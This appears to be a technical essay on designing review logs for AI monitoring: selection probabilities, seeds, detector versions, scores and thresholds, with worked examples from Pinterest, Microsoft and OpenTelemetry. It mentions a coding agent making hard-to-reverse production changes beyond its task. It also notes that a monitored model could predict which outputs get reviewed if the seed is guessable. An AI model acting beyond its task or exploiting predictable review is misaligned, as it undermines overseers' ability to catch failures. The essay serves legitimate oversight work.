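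Labeling the outputs a detector blocks doesn't always require releasing them. If the detector blocks a finished chat reply, a reviewer can still read it and judge whether it broke the standard. A team needs to release some blocked outputs at random, and accept the risks, only if it wants to learn what happens after release.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to set the probability of an extra review. A cheap rater, such as an AI model, rates every output, and an expensive one, such as a person, rates some of them at random. Each output contributes

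G + (H − G) × ξ / π

to the average, where G is the cheap rating, H is the expensive one, and ξ is 1 if the output got an expensive rating and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a detector gives a failed output a 0.1 chance of being a failure, and π is 0.02. With a review, the output contributes 0.1 + 0.9/0.02 = 45.1. Without one, it contributes 0.1. The average over many draws is 0.02 × 45.1 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 1, which is the correct count for one failure. The detector's mistake makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

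If π is the same for every output, the best value is

π = √[(cost of G / cost of H) × E / (V − E)]

where V is the variance of the expensive ratings and E is the average squared difference between the two raters. For a human rating that costs 100 times as much as an automated one, and an E that is a fifth of V, this gives √(0.01 × 0.25), or 5%. If the cheap rater's errors are nearly as large as V, it is better to have the expensive rater rate everything. When π can vary, the best choice is to make it proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on each output, up to a maximum of 1.

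Angelopoulos and colleagues consider only rules that give every output a π above zero. This requirement matters because a team has to estimate where the detector goes wrong. If the detector is confident but mistaken about some kind of output, the estimated error there may be close to zero, which would make π close to zero too unless the team sets a minimum.

### Recording the draw

An auditor who sees a π of 0.05 next to a reviewed output has to trust that somebody made a draw with that probability. If the log also records the draw, the auditor can repeat it.

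One method uses a *seed*, the starting value that determines every number a pseudorandom number generator produces. The numbers look random, but the same seed always gives the same ones. The Decision Service, Microsoft's system for logged random choices, builds its seed from the event's key and an application ID. Including the application ID prevents two applications from making correlated draws. Agarwal and colleagues report that each generator serves exactly one interaction and that the log includes the ID of the policy in use. Anyone with access to the key and both IDs can recompute the probabilities and the choice.

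A seed produces separate random draws only if the values it is built from vary. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes the Microsoft Virtual Agent, which builds its seed from the user's ID and the query so that someone who repeats a question gets the same answer. An earlier version used a supposedly unique ID from another system. When that ID started arriving empty for a large share of the data, the team noticed a mismatch in its offline results. Without the ID, requests that should have had separate draws could share one. In AI oversight, the seed should probably also include a secret, because otherwise anyone with the seed formula, possibly including the monitored model, could predict which outputs reviewers will read.

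OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, stores the random draw itself. A *trace* records a single request's path through a system, and companies usually keep only a sample of traces. Each trace has a 56-bit randomness value, rv, and each sampler has a threshold, th. Under OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specification, the sampler keeps the trace if rv is at least th.

OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* gives "th:c" as an example of a sampling threshold. In hexadecimal, c stands for 12 out of 16, so the threshold is 75% of the way up the range. A sampler keeps a trace if its random value is at or above the threshold, so anyone who has both numbers can check the decision. Random values reach this threshold 25% of the time, so each kept trace counts as four. In another example, the random value is 43.1% of the way up the range, so a sampler would drop the trace at a 25% sampling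 rate and keep it at any rate of 56.9% or more.

All samplers compare the same randomness value with their own thresholds, so a trace kept by a sampler with a lower rate is also kept by any sampler with a higher rate. If one sampler keeps 50% of traces and a later one keeps 10%, the final probability is 10%, whereas two independent draws would give 5%. Similarly, if a 20% route and a 0.5% route in a review pipeline share one random number per output, the 20% route selects everything the 0.5% route does. The combined π is then 0.2, whereas the formula for independent routes would give 0.204. The log should therefore show whether routes share a random number.

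OpenTelemetry doesn't allow a sampling probability of zero. The lowest valid value is 2⁻⁵⁶, and the specification doesn't classify "never" as probability sampling. A trace kept for a non-random reason gets no threshold, so its count is undefined. A review log could likewise leave π blank for an output that a reviewer picked by hand, since entering 1 would wrongly suggest that every output like it was certain to be reviewed.

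For years, tools often didn't pass the probability on. Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* notes that if a monitoring service receives 10% of traces without the sampling rate, its charts can show a tenth of the real traffic. Until recently, users of OpenTelemetry's main programming libraries could accept the wrong numbers, write their own sampler, or switch to a more complex setup. Elastic reported in March 2026 that it had added the missing support for Java, JavaScript and Python.

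### The dispute over unverified randomness

The threshold gives the right count only if the randomness value is random. By default, OpenTelemetry takes that value from the last 56 bits of the trace's ID, though its working group had trouble agreeing on which bits to trust, according to OpenTelemetry's account of the design. If those bits began with the time of day, a 25% sampler would keep every trace from the last six hours of the day and none from the other eighteen, yet still label each kept trace as representing four.

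The W3C, which sets web standards, added a flag that software can use to confirm that those 56 bits are random. Older software may drop the flag, so a missing flag doesn't show that an ID isn't random. When the flag is missing, OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification has samplers treat the ID as random, write the threshold anyway, and put a warning in the software's own log. A proposed change to OpenTelemetry, marked closed, would have had samplers leave out or erase the threshold when they had neither confirmed randomness nor an explicit randomness value.

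Leaving out the threshold discards correct counts wherever old software has merely dropped the flag. Writing it mixes verified and unverified probabilities in one field, and an analyst who reads only the traces won't see the warning. A review pipeline can avoid both problems by keeping the probability and adding a field that records how the system made the draw and whether anyone has verified it.

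### What a fixed threshold still allows

A team that has never randomized can still learn about the effect of its decisions near the threshold if it saved the scores. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, treat an algorithm's decisions as a natural experiment. An output that scores 0.801 probably differs little from one that scores 0.799, yet a threshold of 0.8 selects only the first. Narita and Yata define an approximate propensity score as the average probability of selection in a neighborhood around a case, as the neighborhood shrinks. With a single threshold, this propensity score is 0 below the threshold, 1 above it and 0.5 at it. They prove that the data can identify the effect of a decision only where the propensity score is strictly between 0 and 1, which here means at the threshold. They assume that average outcomes change smoothly with the output's score.

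Narita and Yata applied the method to US pandemic relief for hospitals, which depended on an eligibility formula. In an ordinary regression, an extra $1 million appeared to allow a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. Estimates that used the eligibility cut-off ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million. They conclude that the funding had little or no effect.

The method worked because patient numbers existed for hospitals on both sides of the cut-off, whereas reviewers label outputs on only one side. A review team can therefore use the full comparison only for outcomes it records for every output, such as whether the user repeated the request or the code later failed its tests. The comparison can show how blocking an output affects those outcomes, but not how many failures lie below the threshold.

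The labels above the threshold support a limited guess about the outputs just below it. If 6% of the outputs just above the threshold are failures, and the failure rate changes smoothly with the score, then about 6% of those just below are failures too. This estimate helps a team that wants to lower its threshold slightly. It doesn't help with an output far below the threshold, such as one that scores 0.1, and it works poorly with a detector that gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10, because outputs one point lower may be very different.

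Researchers have also tried to use deterministic logs to evaluate recommenders. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) proposes an estimator that works with or without full support (a nonzero probability of choosing every action). On data from a deterministic system, it had a lower mean squared error than a regression-based estimator. But the paper acknowledges that a log contains no information about the rewards of actions the system never chose.

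### Choosing the probabilities

Once a team decides to randomize, it has to choose the probabilities, and that choice can greatly affect how much data it needs. In one simulation in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026), the goal was to evaluate a policy that picks among the ten best of 10,000 items. A log of 1,000 visits that concentrated on promising items gave an estimate as accurate as a log of 100,000 visits with items chosen uniformly at random.

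If the designer knows the target policy and how likely each item is to earn a reward, the best logging probability is proportional to the target policy's probability times the square root of the reward rate. In oversight, each review corresponds to a visit, each output to an item the reviewer could open, and each failure to a reward. The target policy "review everything" gives all outputs equal weight, so π should be proportional to the square root of the failure rate. If flagged outputs fail 100 times as often as unflagged ones, reviewers should read them ten times as often. In the million-transcript example, where the failure rates differed by about that much, reviewers read flagged transcripts 40 times as often.

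Detector scores are only noisy guides to failure rates, and Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy estimates directly makes the final result less precise. They recommend moving each estimate toward the average by a fraction

w = ε² / (ε² + σ²)

where ε² is the variance of the estimation errors and σ² is the variance of the true rates. If the two are equal, every estimate moves halfway to the average. With no knowledge of the reward rates at all, the safest logging policy is the target policy itself, which for a review team means a simple random sample.

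Giving some items a probability of zero can reduce the total error when the sample is small, because very low probabilities produce very large weights. Douglas and colleagues warn against taking this too far, because variance shrinks as the sample grows but the bias from missing support doesn't. In their extreme case, a log contains only items that the target policy would never choose, so the estimate is always zero, which gives it no variance but makes it useless. A pipeline that never reviews unflagged outputs produces the same kind of estimate for those outputs.

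Companies often can't deploy the ideal probabilities, either because the serving system can't compute them for each user or because building a separate logging policy for every target takes too much engineering work. Microsoft's support bot, for example, began with a mix of rules and models that returned one best answer, and the available scores were on different scales. The team first tried showing a uniformly random answer on a small share of requests. Karampatziakis and colleagues calculate that with 20 possible answers and a 10% rate of random choice, a log can be only as useful as one 1% as long for evaluating a policy that agrees with the old one half the time and otherwise chooses at random. The team then ranked the candidate answers and gave each rank a fixed weight. With weights of 8, 1 and 1, for example, the top answer would appear 80% of the time. This rough method gave much more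 reliable estimates. A review team whose detector isn't calibrated could set π by rank in the same way.

Douglas and colleagues tested several rules of this kind, each with a single setting, with 100,000 items and a target policy that picks among the best 200. One of them, the top-k rule, chooses with equal probability among the k items with the highest estimated reward. Another gives every item a probability proportional to its estimated reward raised to a power d. With 1,000 visits, the top-k rule had the lower mean squared error (3.9 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.0 × 10⁻⁵). With 100,000 visits, the two rules had almost equal errors.

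The top-k rule did well because the target policy chose only from its 200 top-ranked items. A review team's target policy is "review everything", which covers all outputs. If the team used the top-k rule, it would read only the highest-scoring outputs, as it would with a fixed threshold. The power rule suits review better, and it is the same as the square-root rule when d = 0.5 and the failure estimates are accurate. It gives every output a chance of being reviewed only if no estimate is zero, so the team also needs a minimum for the selection probability π, similar to the small constant that Pinterest adds in its daily sampling.

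## Detector version, score and flag threshold

With π and a label for every reviewed output, an analyst can estimate how many outputs failed without knowing anything about the detector. To find out whether a lower threshold would have caught more failures, or whether last month's flags are comparable with this month's, the analyst also needs the raw score, the *detector version* (the exact model, prompt and settings that produced the score) and the *flag threshold* in use at the time.

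### Why "flagged" has no fixed meaning

Whether an output is flagged depends on its score and the threshold, so "flagged" means a different set of outputs for each combination of detector version and threshold.

In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models rated the severity of coding agents' sessions from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making changes to production data that were hard to reverse. The session got a 2 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 5 from the later Sonnet 5, a 6 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and a 7 from GPT-5.5. With a threshold of 7, only GPT-5.5 of these four would have flagged it. In another session, which Sonnet 5 scored 3, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. A threshold of 5 on Sonnet 5's scores separates the two sessions, but no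 threshold on GPT-5.5's scores can, because it gave both a 7.

A detector's settings can also affect its scores. In Apollo's tests, turning on "thinking" raised the small models' rank correlation with Apollo's reference scores by 0.06 to 0.09 and made little difference to most of the large ones. A team that turns thinking off to save money has a new detector version, even though the model's name is the same.

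Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared how scoring models and their successors rated several hundred research proposals using the same prompt. Replacing Qwen 3.5 with 3.6 changed 37% of the proposals in the top 30%. The figure was 39% for Gemma 3 to 4 and 59% for Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. Some of this turnover is probably noise, since even the same version doesn't score a proposal identically every time. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning increased the spread of Mistral Small 3.2's scores from 0.31 to 0.53 but left the spread of 3.1's scores unchanged.

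A flag's meaning can change even if the detector stays the same. Some detectors are *probes*, simple classifiers that take the monitored model's internal activations as input. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the monitored model with an updated one. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the change.

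For a million harmless outputs, that rise would increase the number of flags from 10,000 to about 151,000. If reviewers still read 2,000 of them, π for a flagged output would fall from about 0.2 to 0.013. The version field for a probe should therefore also identify the monitored model.

A threshold's false-positive rate also depends on the mix of traffic. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on one benchmark's training data. On that benchmark's test data, two methods had average rates of 5.1% and 6.0%. On a different benchmark, the same thresholds gave 19.5% and 17.4%. The log field should hold the number that the detector compared with the score, because an entry such as "5% false-positive threshold" gives only the target rate.

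Outside services make the version harder to record. OpenAI's moderation guide tells developers to request a model named "omni-moderation-latest". It warns that OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. A log that stores only that name can't show when the model changed. The service returns a flag and a score for each category of harm, but the result fields in the guide don't include the threshold used to set the flag. A team that wants a known threshold has to apply its own to the scores.

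### What each field adds once π is known

As in the Stripe example, the raw score lets an analyst try thresholds the team never used. Suppose the threshold in the million-transcript example was 0.8. Of the 400 flagged failures reviewers found, 300 scored at least 0.9. Of the ten unflagged failures, four scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Each flagged failure counts 5 times and each unflagged one 200 times.

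| Threshold | Transcripts at or above it | Estimated failures among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 (in force) | 10,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60,000 | 2,800 | 70% | 4.7% |

The transcript counts come from the scores of all one million outputs, so the log must include a score for every output, even those nobody reviewed. With only a yes-or-no flag, the analyst could fill in only the row for 0.8. The row for 0.5 is much less certain than the others because its additional 800 failures are estimated from just four that reviewers found.

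Apollo prefers severity scores to yes-or-no detection partly because the team using a monitor can then choose the threshold instead of accepting the builder's. But this works only if the scores are spread out. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a safety model that reasoned before giving its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With a threshold that allowed only 1% false positives, it kept about a tenth of its recall. A scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10 offers at most nine useful thresholds, though averaging several models' scores gives finer steps.

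The version shows whether two scores are comparable. Zhang and Yang describe a scoring model as a function that rates an item on several criteria, takes a weighted sum, adds an offset and converts the result into a score. A new version can change any of these parts, and each change needs a different repair:

- If only the offset changes, all scores move in the same direction and the items keep their order. A formula can convert old scores into new ones.
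- If the weights change, some items trade places. Two items with the same old score can get different new scores, so no formula based on the old score can work, and the team has to rescore the saved items.
- If the conversion flattens, many items get the same score. The new version can't tell them apart, and the team shouldn't use it.

Mistral Small 3.2 flattened the scores, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though it wrote a different rationale for each. Qwen's scores mostly shifted by an offset, becoming about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. But a single conversion formula can correct the average without making individual scores match, and Zhang and Yang found that it removed less than 8% of the item-by-item variation.

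A team can look for such changes by scoring a fixed set of items with both versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the study's five shifts. The result can depend on which items are scored. On test items that Zhang and Yang had built or selected for the purpose, Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, but on the wider pool the difference was 0.11 and could have been chance. A random sample of past outputs is probably a better guide than a set of clear-cut examples.

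The comparison is possible only while the old version still runs. During the essay study, the researchers lost access to one model version when its provider restricted it. A team should therefore save each score when the detector produces it, instead of recomputing it later.

The version should also cover the software around the model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that having models debate an answer can change many decisions. But nobody can tell whether the debate caused the change unless the log records when the software misread a response or fell back on a default.

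Keeping the code of each old version also helps when a log spans several versions. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with one row from each of two recommenders, only one of which resembles the target policy. Weighting each row by its own propensity gives an estimate with a variance of 64.27, and dropping the row from the dissimilar recommender reduces this to 4.27. The paper's *balanced* estimator keeps every row and divides by the average probability of the logged action across all the logging policies. Its variance is never higher than that of ordinary weighting.

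Suppose a team changes its detector halfway through a month. During the first half, reviewers find a failure that had a π of 0.005 because the old detector didn't flag it. The new detector would have flagged it and given it a π of 0.2. Averaging the two gives 0.1025, so the failure counts as about 10 failures instead of 200. To calculate this, the team has to run each version on outputs from the other half of the month. The method also assumes that the two halves had the same mix of outputs.

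The threshold determines which scores cause an output to be flagged. It needs its own field because a team can change it without changing the detector, and an unrecorded change can look like a change in the outputs. The log should also say whether a score exactly equal to the threshold counts as flagged. With whole-number scores, flagging "at least 7" instead of "above 7" can add thousands of flagged outputs.

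### What the fields reveal about enrichment

*Enrichment* means deliberately oversampling outputs thought likely to be failures. π shows how strongly a team favored an output, and the other fields help show on what basis. An analyst can compare π with the detector score across outputs scored by the same detector version. If π jumps at the threshold, the team selected by flag. If π rises gradually with the score, or differs between coding sessions and chats, the team selected by *features*, meaning anything it knew about the output before review. If failures and non-failures with identical features have different values of π, someone selected by label.

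Weighting by 1/π corrects all three, but large weights make estimates less precise. An analyst who knows what the selection was based on can work out which results need no weights.

| Enrichment by | Correct without weights | Needs a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Recall and false-positive rate | Precision, predicted chance of failure, overall failure rate |
| Features | Failure rate among outputs with the same features | Overall failure rate, recall |
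| Flag | Failure rate among outputs with the same version and score | Overall failure rate, recall |

### Enrichment by label in ad systems

Engineers who train models to predict ad clicks select examples by label. They already know whether each displayed ad was clicked, but clicks are rare and storing billions of non-clicks is expensive. They therefore keep the clicks and discard most non-clicks, a practice called *negative downsampling*.

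A model trained on such data predicts too many clicks. Suppose a certain kind of ad gets 100 clicks and 10,000 non-clicks, and the system keeps 1% of the non-clicks. The model sees 100 of each and predicts a click rate of 0.5. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system that served over 750 million daily users and corrected its predictions with

q = p / (p + (1 − p)/w)

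where p is the model's prediction, w is the fraction of non-clicks kept and q is the corrected prediction. With p = 0.5 and w = 0.01, q is 0.5/50.5, or about 0.0099, which matches the true rate of 100 in 10,100. Without a record of w, the model could still rank ads, but nobody could convert its predictions into click rates.

Google corrected for sampling during training instead of adjusting the predictions. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, kept every search in which the user clicked at least one ad and a fraction r of the searches without a click. In training, they weighted each row from a search without a click by 1/r. They didn't have to estimate these weights because they had set r. Discarding a large share of the searches without clicks had very little effect on accuracy.

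Each row needs its own probability because non-clicks in Google's method don't all have the same weight. An unclicked ad has a weight of 1 if the user clicked another ad in the same search, and 1/r otherwise.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, extend Facebook's type of correction to non-clicks kept at different rates. The odds in the sample are the true odds divided by π, the probability of keeping a non-click with those features. If a system keeps 1% of non-clicks on phones and 10% on computers, a prediction of 0.5 in the sample means a click rate of 0.0099 on phones but 0.091 on computers. Wang and colleagues build this correction into the training and prove that, in large samples and if the click model has the right form, it is at least as precise as weighting by 1/π. A non-click with a tiny π can dominate a weighted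 model, whereas the correction uses the logarithm of π, which changes much more slowly.

A review team can select outputs by label only after someone has reviewed them, and it often does so when it builds a training or test set. Suppose a team knew the labels of all million transcripts and made a test set from the 4,000 failures and a random 4,000 of the other 996,000. In both the test set and the population, the detector flags half of the failures and 0.8% of the others. Its precision is 20% in the population but 98.4% in the test set, where it flags 2,000 failures and raises 32 false alarms. Putting 0.984 and w = 0.004 into the Facebook formula gives about 0.2, the precision in the population.

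No such correction exists for failures that researchers create. Apollo's sessions contained failures that a language model had inserted into real work, and Apollo points out that the distribution of these failures reflects its own choices about what to insert. Researchers can use the sessions to find which monitors agree best with Apollo's reference scores, but not to estimate how often coding agents fail.

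### Enrichment by features

Suppose a company has 10,000 coding sessions and 90,000 chats, and reviewers read a random 1,000 of each. They find 100 failures in the coding sessions and 10 in the chats. The failure rates of 10% and 1% are correct without weights, since the reviewers chose at random within each group. Only the overall rate needs to be weighted by each group's share of the total, which gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 5.5%.

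The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts failure from features. If the features include everything that affected selection, then selection changes how often each combination of features appears in the training data, but not the failure rate for that combination. The model then needs no correction for selection, as long as it is flexible enough to fit each combination's failure rate. If reviewers favored long sessions and the model doesn't include session length, its predictions will be wrong for a typical mix of sessions.

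Pinterest uses this method to measure how experiments affect the share of views going to a given category of content. Xu and colleagues divide content into ranges by risk score, estimate the share of each range that belongs to the category, and multiply it by the range's share of all views. Each range needs enough labeled items. When Pinterest weighted its sampling by views alone, about 80% of the sample scored below 0.1, and each range above 0.3 had about 2%. Weighting by views multiplied by score gave every range at least 7% of the sample.

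Pinterest compared the score-based method with direct labeling about 300 times, and the method's 95% interval contained the directly measured value in 92% of cases. But individual estimates can be further off. In one experiment that removed content above a certain score, the method showed a 27% drop in the target category, while direct labeling showed 19%. The method also assumes that items with the same score are equally likely to belong to the target category, whatever kind of content they are. Xu and colleagues warn that AI-generated images may be more common among art than among home decor with the same score.

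### Enrichment by flag

The detector computes a flag from the score and the threshold, so an analyst can treat the flag like any other feature, but only if the log records the detector version, the score and the threshold. Otherwise, "flagged" may combine outputs that scored above 0.8 on one version with those that scored above 0.6 on another. These groups can have different failure rates, and their shares of the population may have changed during the month.

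A failure model also needs the score, because topic and length don't explain why the detector flagged one coding session and not another. In the million-transcript example, 20% of flagged transcripts and 0.2% of unflagged ones are failures. A model trained only on flagged transcripts, without their scores, would predict a failure rate near 20% for an ordinary transcript with the same topic and length. Adding the scores corrects predictions in the score range that reviewers have sampled, but it can't correct those below the threshold unless reviewers also read some unflagged outputs.

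### How Pinterest samples by risk score

In its daily estimates of rule-breaking content, Pinterest uses the risk score only to select items, not to flag or label them. The published description of this method is unusually complete.

Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight

weight = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views that day, s is the risk score, and ν and γ control how much each of them matters. With both at zero, all items have the same weight. With ν at 1 and γ at 0, only the views count. Pinterest uses 1 for both, so the weight is the number of views times the risk score plus ε, the small positive floor. New items that have no score yet get a substitute, such as the day's median.

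To draw the sample, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item and calculates −log(U)/weight. It keeps the m items with the smallest results, where m is the number of labels it can afford. The largest result among the items it keeps is a constant, τ, which it stores. An item enters the sample if its result is no larger than τ, so its inclusion probability is approximately

π ≈ 1 − exp(−weight × τ)

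If τ is 0.01, an item with a weight of 5 has a π of about 0.049, and one with a weight of 300 has a π of about 0.95. Storing τ once per day is therefore enough to calculate π for any item whose weight is known, including items the system didn't select.

For small samples, π is close to m times the item's share of the total weight. Dobi and colleagues' shorthand leaves out m. This doesn't affect their estimate, because m cancels when they divide one weighted sum by another. But if a team logged the shorthand as π and used it to estimate a total, the result would be m times too large.

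The estimate is the weighted views of rule-breaking items divided by the weighted views of all items. An item's selection probability rises with its views, so under Pinterest's settings the views cancel out and its influence depends only on its score. A rule-breaking item with a score of 0.01 counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

For each daily run, Pinterest saves:

- the sampled items, with their weights and their views by segment, such as country or part of the site
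- the language model's labels, with the versions of the model, the prompt and the written policy
- measures of precision, including the width of the interval and the share of positives
- the number of tokens used and the cost

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest ties every label to a policy version that nobody can edit afterward. The company also tests its labelers against a set of expert-labeled examples, and it publishes each update to that set as a new version that nobody can edit.

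The list of saved items doesn't include the risk model's version. The estimate doesn't depend on it, because the stored weights already reflect the scores, but anyone comparing scores from different months would need it. The labeling model's version matters more, since a new labeler can change what counts as a violation. On one policy, Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single human reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 percentage points more of the violations than the reviewer, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 points fewer. GPT-5.4 found 8 points fewer in one configuration and 2 points more when it also had the complete policy document. Pinterest fixes the model version where it can and periodically relabels old samples so that results remain comparable.

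When Pinterest updates the risk model, it calculates the estimate with the old scores and with the new ones, and optionally without scores. The results should agree within their margins of error. Dobi and colleagues report that the updates have modestly changed the margins of error but not the level of the estimates.

Using the risk score gives Pinterest many more positive examples for the same number of labels. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, the share of positives was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as when sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, adding the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46% with 10,000 labels. Relying on the score too heavily widened the interval. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sample was positive, but a few items had such large weights that the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1.

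Dobi and colleagues also made the simulated risk score worse at separating violations from other content:

| Quality of the risk score | Bias, relative to the true rate | Width of interval | Positives in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% |
| Moderately degraded | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% |
| Severely degraded | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% |

The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the intervals became 27% and 63% wider. Sampling by views alone would have made the interval about 85% wider than the original, so even the severely degraded score helped. A common measure of how much uneven weights reduce the useful sample size barely changed, so Pinterest also monitors the number of positives.

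The simulation is less informative about violations that the risk model misses completely. Even in the severe case, violations had an average score of 0.5, so most still had a good chance of selection. The simulated floor was one in a million, so a violation with a score of zero would have been hundreds of thousands of times less likely to enter the sample than an ordinary item with the same number of views. The estimator would still be unbiased over endless repetitions, but a real team could go years without drawing such an item. A team worried about failures that its detector can't recognize should set a much higher floor and accept fewer positives per label.

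## How a logged probability goes wrong, and how to test it

A log can have a probability in every row and still give wrong totals. The recorded probability may belong to a choice that an editor later overrode, or a program may have calculated it afterward from data that had changed. Dividing by small probabilities magnifies such errors. An output with a probability of 0.005 should count 200 times, but if the log rounds that to 0.01, the output counts only 100 times.

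### Recording at the moment of choice

Microsoft's Decision Service chose news stories for MSN's homepage, among other uses. As soon as it made a choice, it logged the context, the action and the probability together under a key identifying the event. The click or other reward arrived later with the same key, often through a different system. A separate component used the key to join the two records.

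Agarwal and colleagues built the service after they and others had repeatedly seen custom-built systems fail. They say companies rarely publish such failures, which makes their account unusually useful.

A review pipeline can follow the same rule by having the sampler write a row each time it selects or skips an output. The row records the output's identifier, score, detector version, flag threshold and π. The reviewer's label arrives later under the same identifier.

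### Errors in practice and their counterparts in oversight

Some systems log a reference to a visitor's data instead of the data itself. If another process then updates the visitor's browsing history, engineers train on a history that the system didn't have when it chose what to show. In oversight, π might depend on how many of a user's earlier outputs the detector had flagged. An analyst who looks up that count a month later may find a higher number and calculate the wrong π. The log should therefore hold a copy of every value the sampler used.

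MSN's editors sometimes lock a breaking story in place, which can override the system's choice. Suppose the system picked a sports article with probability 0.9 and the editors' story replaced it. A typical log would pair the editors' story with 0.9, the probability of the sports article, which nobody saw. The same thing happens in oversight when a reviewer skips a transcript, a supervisor substitutes an urgent one, or a full queue drops some.

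Suppose the audit in the million-transcript example draws 4,950 unflagged transcripts, 500 of them very long, and reviewers skip half of the long ones. If four of the ten failures were in long transcripts, reviewers will miss about two of them. Each failure they find has a weight of 200, so the estimate for unflagged transcripts falls from 2,000 failures to 1,600. If the log has a row for every transcript drawn and marks the skipped ones, an analyst can give each failure found in a long transcript a weight of 400, which brings the estimate back to 2,000. This correction assumes that the skipped long transcripts contained failures as often as the reviewed ones.

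Engineers also sometimes feed the logged probability into a model by accident, because it sits next to the context in the log. In the million-transcript example, π and the failure rate are both much higher for flagged transcripts, so a new detector given π as an input could learn to predict failure largely from π. It would do well on old transcripts but couldn't score new ones properly, because a transcript has no π until a detector has scored it.

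Rewards that arrive at different speeds cause another error. Readers click quickly on clickbait articles, so a system that learns from each click as it arrives can temporarily overrate them. Similarly, reviewers finish short transcripts before long ones, so a team that estimates the failure rate before all the labels are in will give short transcripts too much weight.

Agarwal and colleagues simulated these kinds of errors with MSN data. They damaged the training data, trained a policy on it, and compared their estimate of the policy's performance from that data with their estimate from test data. With undamaged training data, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

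| Simulated error | What they changed | Factor between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven delays | Clicks on two popular articles arrived early | 1.3 |
| Overridden choices | An override replaced 10% of logged actions | 3.0 |
| Choice used as a feature | A new feature marked the article that the system chose | 8.7 |
| Changed feature | Default values replaced 20% of browsing histories | 1.2 |
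| Missing feature | User demographics were absent | 2.4 |

The table shows that overriding one choice in ten can make an estimate useless. It doesn't rank the errors by importance, because each factor depends partly on how much data the error damaged.

### How the Decision Service prevents them

In the Decision Service, a policy only calculates a probability for each action, and one separate layer makes all the random draws. The logged probability is therefore the one used in the draw. In a review pipeline, one function could take each output's π, make the draw and write the log row, so that no other program picks outputs for the random sample.

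Engineers can use the logged event key, application ID and policy ID to load the old policy and repeat its decisions offline. Agarwal and colleagues found several faults by looking for the point where the repeated run first differed from the original. In some cases, this showed them that the system had dropped data. Repeating a run also helped them trace an MSN model's poor performance to a bug in the learning software.

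Because rewards arrive after uneven delays, the service waits a fixed time before it passes any event to the learning software. On MSN it waited ten minutes for every article, however quickly the clicks came in. If no reward arrives in time, the service records a default, such as zero.

A review team can also use a fixed waiting time, but it shouldn't record a missing label as a negative, as click logs do with a missing click. A visitor who hasn't clicked after ten minutes probably won't, but a transcript without a label may still be a failure. The log needs a separate value for "no label yet", and the team should look into any transcripts that still have it at the deadline.

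These measures don't stop an editor from overriding a choice after the service has made it. When an editor does this, the log has the right probability for the original choice, but the click is a response to something else. The row also needs a field for what the visitor saw, much as Stripe logs both the original decision and the actual one.

### When recalculating gives a different probability

Recent work on training language models shows why it is risky to rely on calculating the probability later from the saved context and policy.

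In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing it at random from a probability distribution, so each token has a propensity. For speed, developers use one program, the generating engine, to write the answers and another, the training engine, to update the model. Both load the same model weights and should assign the same probability to each token.

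The engine that generates text and the engine used in training often assign different probabilities to the same token. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which the generating engine gave a probability of 1 and the training engine a probability of 0. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces a sentence the generating engine wrote while answering a mathematics problem: "The problem states that there exist real numbers". Most tokens in the sentence had almost identical probabilities in both engines, but at the word "that", the training engine's most likely token was a colon followed by a line break.

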